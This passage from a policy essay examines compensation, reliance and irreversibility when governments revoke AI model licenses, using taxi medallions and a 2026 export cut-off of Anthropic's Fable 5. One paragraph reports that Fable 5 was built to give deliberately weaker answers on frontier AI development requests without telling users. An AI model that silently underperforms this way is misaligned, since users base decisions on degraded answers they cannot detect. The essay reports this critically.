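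This argument works only if governments mostly ban things for good reasons. Once a developer has paid to train a model, it can't recover the money, so officials can demand concessions that it would have refused beforehand. Anthropic made its promises to the Commerce Department in June 2026 while its newest models were off the market. Some of those promises plainly concerned safety, but a government that can get promises by blocking a finished product might be tempted to do it again for worse reasons.

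Kaplow discusses an extreme version of this temptation, in which a government seizes all private capital once and promises never to do it again. An unexpected seizure would raise a great deal of money without having discouraged earlier investment, but few investors would trust the government afterwards. He distinguishes this from ordinary regulation because people who expect a ban on dangerous products make fewer of them, while people who expect confiscation invest less in everything. He also accepts that officials may single out political opponents, and that a duty to compensate might help to restrain them.

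Both sides therefore have reason to support compensation only for arbitrary revocations, but someone has to decide which revocations were arbitrary. Kaplow objects that anyone who can identify a bad decision could correct it instead, although he adds that the prospect of paying might make officials more careful. Compensation is also justified for AI models because reversing a wrongful order does not recover the developer's lost sales.

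### The transitional gains trap

Compensation is also tempting because revocation often hurts people who never received a favor from the government. *The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) argues that a government privilege enriches its first holders. Later entrants buy it from them at a price that reflects its future profits, so they earn only a normal return. If the government then ends the privilege, the buyers lose their money while the first holders keep their gains. The buyers will therefore fight to keep the privilege, even though it doesn't make them better off than anyone else.

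New York's taxi medallions are a good test of this idea. In 1937 the city capped the number of taxis, and it let owners sell their permits. The Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020) traced what happened to the price:

| Date | Price of a medallion |
|---|---|
| After the Second World War | $2,500 |
| 1985 | $100,000 |
| March 2014 | $1,164,378 |
| January 2018 | $188,796 |
| November 2019 | $164,518 |

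The average medallion price fell by about 86 percent, though the figures are not perfectly comparable because the 2014 average is for corporate medallions at a city auction and the later ones are for sales between owners. Uber and similar companies had entered the market in the meantime. By early 2018, app-based companies were making about 600,000 trips a day, while medallion taxis' daily trips had fallen from 485,000 to 296,000.

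Recent buyers bore the losses, as Tullock would have predicted. Mohammed Hoque, a driver in Queens who earned about $30,000 a year, bought a medallion in 2014 with a loan that required him to pay $1.7 million. More than 950 owners had filed for bankruptcy by the time the task force reported, and two-thirds of medallion transfers in 2019 were foreclosures.

In other ways the history fits less well. Early buyers did much better than normal. The Manhattan Institute calculates that medallion prices rose more than 2,700 percent between 1975 and 2013, well ahead of the stock market. Rosenthal, who investigated the market for the New York Times, found that by the end, risky loans and deliberate overpayment by some industry leaders had pushed prices far above medallions' real worth. Part of the crash was therefore the end of a bubble, which would have hurt buyers even without Uber.

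The trap also proved easier to escape than economists had expected. In 2004 the economist John Kay argued that New York could not deregulate taxis because doing so would wipe out medallion owners' savings (Kay, *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*). Ten years later the city was letting app-based cars compete under a different kind of license, without first buying them out.

The city still ended up paying for part of the damage. It agreed with a large lender to reduce eligible loans to at most $170,000, after a $30,000 grant for each, and a reserve fund guaranteed the new loans (City of New York, 2022). By January 2023 the program had provided $356 million in debt relief on 1,789 medallions, or about $199,000 each (City of New York, 2023). The total had reached $475 million by May 2025, with roughly 200 loans still to settle (citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Bhairavi Desai, Executive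 Director of New York Taxi Workers Alliance*, 2025). The city had a particular responsibility to these owners because it had auctioned 400 medallions for about $359 million shortly before the crash.

No court had ordered this relief, and a lawsuit over similar losses in Chicago suggests that none would have. Medallions there had cost upward of $360,000, according to the Institute for Justice. Their owners argued that the city had taken their property by letting Uber in. Judge Richard Posner (2016) rejected the claim for the Seventh Circuit appeals court in *Illinois Transportation Trade v. City of Chicago*. He reasoned that a medallion gave its owner the right to run a taxi, not a right to be free from competition, just as a coffee shop's license does not let it stop a tea shop from opening. Confiscating the medallions would have been different. But a legislature can generally change or end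 a right it created, because otherwise statutes would be "ratchets, creating rights that could never be retracted".

An AI license holder that objected to new competition would probably do no better. Congress can avoid most of Tullock's trap by licensing every developer that meets the standard, because a license has little scarcity value when the number is unlimited. If Congress did limit the number, banning resale would not avoid the trap. Investors would instead bid up the shares of licensed companies, and would then resist licensing more developers.

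### How much can a short suspension cost?

Unlike a taxi medallion, which can last for decades, a frontier model leads the market only briefly. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the top model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks between 2024 and mid-2026. The June controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, more than a third of that time. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, nearly the full seven weeks.

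Those fractions overstate the damage because a model goes on earning money after it loses the lead. To take an invented example, suppose that a model's income halves every four months from its launch, and that investors again discount income at 10 percent a year. A suspension that began at launch would cost the following share of the model's lifetime value:

| Length of suspension | Share of lifetime value lost |
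|---|---|
| 18 days | 10% |
| 45 days | 24% |
| 135 days | 55% |

A steady 30 percent yearly risk of revocation would reduce the same model's value by only about 12 percent, compared with 75 percent for the license that earned a constant income, because most of the money would come in before anyone revoked the permission. For investors in a single model, the main risk is therefore revocation in its first few months. Later years matter more to investors in the company, because an agency that turns against a developer could also delay its next model.

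The calculation leaves out customers who switch to a rival during a suspension and never come back. June's events should offer some evidence of how many do.

### What did the June cut-off change?

The immediate disruption was mostly limited because Anthropic kept its other models running. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, software that tried to use Fable 5 that evening got an error message pointing to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Customers who had upgraded their accounts after the launch could get a partial refund if they canceled by about June 20 (Happy Mag's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown sparks backlash just four days after launch*). Fable 5 had also been on sale for only three days, so few customers had had time to depend on it, and the same order would have done far more harm a year after launch. One customer that said it already depended on the model, Legion LegalTech, sued over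 the loss.

Ashish Tandon, who runs the Indian security company Indusface, said in Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* that the cut-off broke a long-standing assumption that anyone who pays for the best technology can keep using it. In an analysis on Mondaq, a law firm likewise warned international companies that they could suddenly lose tools they need. Both are warnings about future risk, and neither source includes a count of customers who left.

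The available spending data are hard to interpret. The payments company Ramp tracked about 70,000 American businesses and found that Fable 5's share of their spending on Anthropic's tools leveled off at 11 percent, according to 24 Kanal's *Користувачі масово відмовляються від найкращих продуктів Anthropic на користь дешевих аналогів*, a Ukrainian report. Adoption was slower than for Anthropic's earlier flagship models even after the controls ended, but the report attributes this to the model's high price. Many companies kept Fable 5 for their hardest tasks and used older Anthropic models or open Chinese ones for routine work. Ramp's sample also leaves out the foreign customers with the most reason to leave.

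The same report says OpenAI's annualized revenue rose to $40 billion, helped by GPT-5.6, a much cheaper model. Anthropic's reached $65 billion in July, but investors had expected about $80 billion. The cut-off may have contributed to both results, but prices could also explain them, and the government had initially restricted GPT-5.6 too.

The evidence about investors' decisions is weaker still. Japan Today quotes the entrepreneur Martin Varsavsky, who wrote that any startup making frontier models is now "at the mercy of the government". Investors who agreed with him would demand a higher return before funding such a startup, but his comment does not show that any did. A fall in investment would also be hard to attribute to the power to revoke, given everything else that happened in the industry that summer.

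Allied governments reacted more openly. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) reports that the order confirmed European fears of an American "kill switch" and revived calls for "sovereign AI", meaning models, data and computing power that a country controls itself. Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* describes similar reactions in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands, where some public figures called access to frontier models critical infrastructure. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) urged European governments to prioritize control of their digital dependencies.

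The European Union was already planning to reduce its dependence on American technology before the cut-off. The German Marshall Fund's *Europe Tackles Tech Sovereignty* concludes that the cut-off reinforced an existing view of the White House as unreliable. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Britain and the EU also lobbied for exemptions from the order. They would have had less reason to do so if they'd had good models of their own. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argues that Europe has been too slow both to build such models and to secure access to American ones. New budgets, chip purchases or contracts with local developers would be better evidence of a change in policy than speeches made in the week of the shutdown.

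American officials may see this dependence as an advantage. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes frontier models as a new instrument of US influence and reports that in early July the administration was still withholding the most powerful ones from allies. This influence may not last if Washington uses it often, because each cut-off gives allies another reason to pay for alternatives.

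### Weights that nobody can recall

A government can have a hosted model switched off within hours, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Revocation can still stop law-abiding domestic companies from selling an open-weight model, but the users officials fear most are criminals and foreign agencies, and it is least effective against them.

This changes how a regulator should treat uncertainty before release. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that when a decision cannot be undone, waiting for better information has value in itself. They had in mind decisions such as whether to build on wild land, but the reasoning also applies to releasing model weights.

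Suppose that publishing a model's weights would bring $1,000 million in benefits if the model is safe and cause $5,000 million in harm if it is dangerous, with a 10 percent chance of danger. Publishing at once has an expected value of $400 million (90 percent of $1,000 million, minus 10 percent of $5,000 million), so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favors it. Now suppose the developer hosts the model for a year first. Officials learn whether the model is dangerous and can switch it off quickly if it is, but the delay reduces the benefits of a safe release to $900 million. The expected value rises to $810 million (90 percent of $900 million), because the developer publishes the weights only if the model proves safe.

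With the same figures, waiting is the worse choice if the chance of danger is below about 2 percent, because the loss from delay then exceeds the harm it avoids. A year of hosting may also reveal less than the example assumes, since users of a hosted model cannot retrain it or strip out its safeguards. A reviewer should therefore test a version with the safeguards removed before approving publication.

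The same irreversibility protects foreign customers against the kind of cut-off that happened in June, which no hosted service can do. A Canadian hospital with its own copy of an open-weight model doesn't have to worry that a letter from the Commerce Department will end its access. If the United States made it very hard to publish American weights, those customers might choose Chinese open models, which no American agency reviews.

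These considerations support a stricter review for publishing a model's weights than for hosting it, but mainly for the most capable models. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, blocking a new one prevents little harm and still denies users the security of a permanent copy. Hosted models also need some review, because a thief who copies the weights can make a hosted model as hard to recall as a published one. The reviewer should therefore check how well the developer protects the weights.

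### Can revocation be made less disruptive?

Published criteria turn arbitrary risk into risk that a developer can control, because a developer that knows which dangerous abilities will lead to a suspension can test for them and repair the model before launch. This works only if the criteria are specific. In FDA v. Wages and White Lion (2025), makers of flavored vaping liquids complained that the Food and Drug Administration had rejected their products for lacking evidence it had not clearly asked for in its guidance. The Supreme Court unanimously decided that the agency had stayed close enough to its guidance on that point. Vague criteria would give AI developers just as little protection.

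Officials can also restrict only a model's dangerous uses. In June, they could have told Anthropic to block Fable 5's work on software flaws while leaving it available for medicine or translation. Kaplow gives a general reason to prefer partial restrictions to delayed ones. The first measures in a well-designed reform usually do the most good, so putting 90 percent of it into effect at once loses less than a tenth of the benefit, while delaying the whole reform loses all of the benefit until it begins. Immediately blocking a model's few most dangerous uses could likewise prevent most of the harm and preserve most of the income.

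However, partial restrictions can mislead users. AI Central reports that Fable 5, at launch, was designed to give weaker answers to requests it classified as frontier AI development, without telling the user. Developers found out within hours, and Anthropic apologized and made the restriction visible. If a government ordered a similar hidden limit, a firm might base decisions on poor answers without knowing they had been weakened. An order should therefore require the developer to tell users what it has restricted, unless doing so would help an attacker.

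Another protection is a fallback model. Opus 4.8 could do much of Fable 5's work in June, and a firm that had tested its software with both would have had only a short interruption. Congress could require developers to keep an approved older model available, but this would not help if the government's dispute was with the whole company. A customer with a critical service therefore needs a fallback from another developer, and a foreign customer may want one that the US government can't cut off. Keeping a second model ready takes extra testing, which the customer pays for even if access is never cut off.

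Fixed terms suit frontier models unusually well. In the example where income halves every four months, a model earns about 89 percent of its lifetime value in its first year. A one-year license that the government could end only for a proven danger would therefore give investors most of what they need, while committing the government for just a year. A one-year license in the first example, where income is constant at $100 million a year, would be worth only about $95 million. Congress would need to set longer terms for rights that support durable investments, such as permission to operate a data center.

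A wind-down period gives existing users time to move. Kaplow argues that this kind of relief lets harm continue, and that exempting existing products can leave everyone else worse off than giving no relief, because the exempt companies may also gain protection from new competition. Shavell is more sympathetic to companies that complied with an earlier rule. They have already paid for one set of precautions, and a small improvement in the standard may not justify making them pay for another. A developer that built secure facilities to last year's standard could reasonably get some months to upgrade them, but it should get no extra time if the old facilities would let thieves copy a dangerous model.

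Customers may also have relied on a model without a legal right to it. Kaplow thinks reliance is a circular argument for relief, because people can reasonably expect protection only if the law already provides it. The Supreme Court took reliance more seriously in Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California (2020). The case concerned DACA, which let about 700,000 people who had come to the United States illegally as children stay and work for renewable two-year periods. The Trump administration tried to end the program in 2017. It argued that nobody could claim to have relied on DACA, because the permission was temporary and officials had stated that it conferred no rights.

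The Court held, by five votes to four, that officials still had to consider people's reliance on the program. Participants had started degrees, careers and businesses, and their employers and families depended on them. The department could have decided that these interests deserved little weight, but it had ignored them, along with options such as a longer wind-down. This approach partly avoids Kaplow's circle because it assumes only that ending the program would disrupt people's lives and that officials should weigh the disruption, not that people were entitled to have the program continue.

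Under the same reasoning, an agency that withdrew an AI model might have to consider hospitals and businesses that had built services on it, even if they had no entitlement and no right to a hearing. The FRONTIER Act would let judges overturn a final suspension order that was arbitrary, the standard the Court applied in Regents. Export-control orders like the one in June are exempt from that kind of review. Where the rule applies, an agency can usually satisfy it by explaining why the danger outweighs the disruption, so a hospital might gain a reasoned decision and a few more weeks of service before losing the model.
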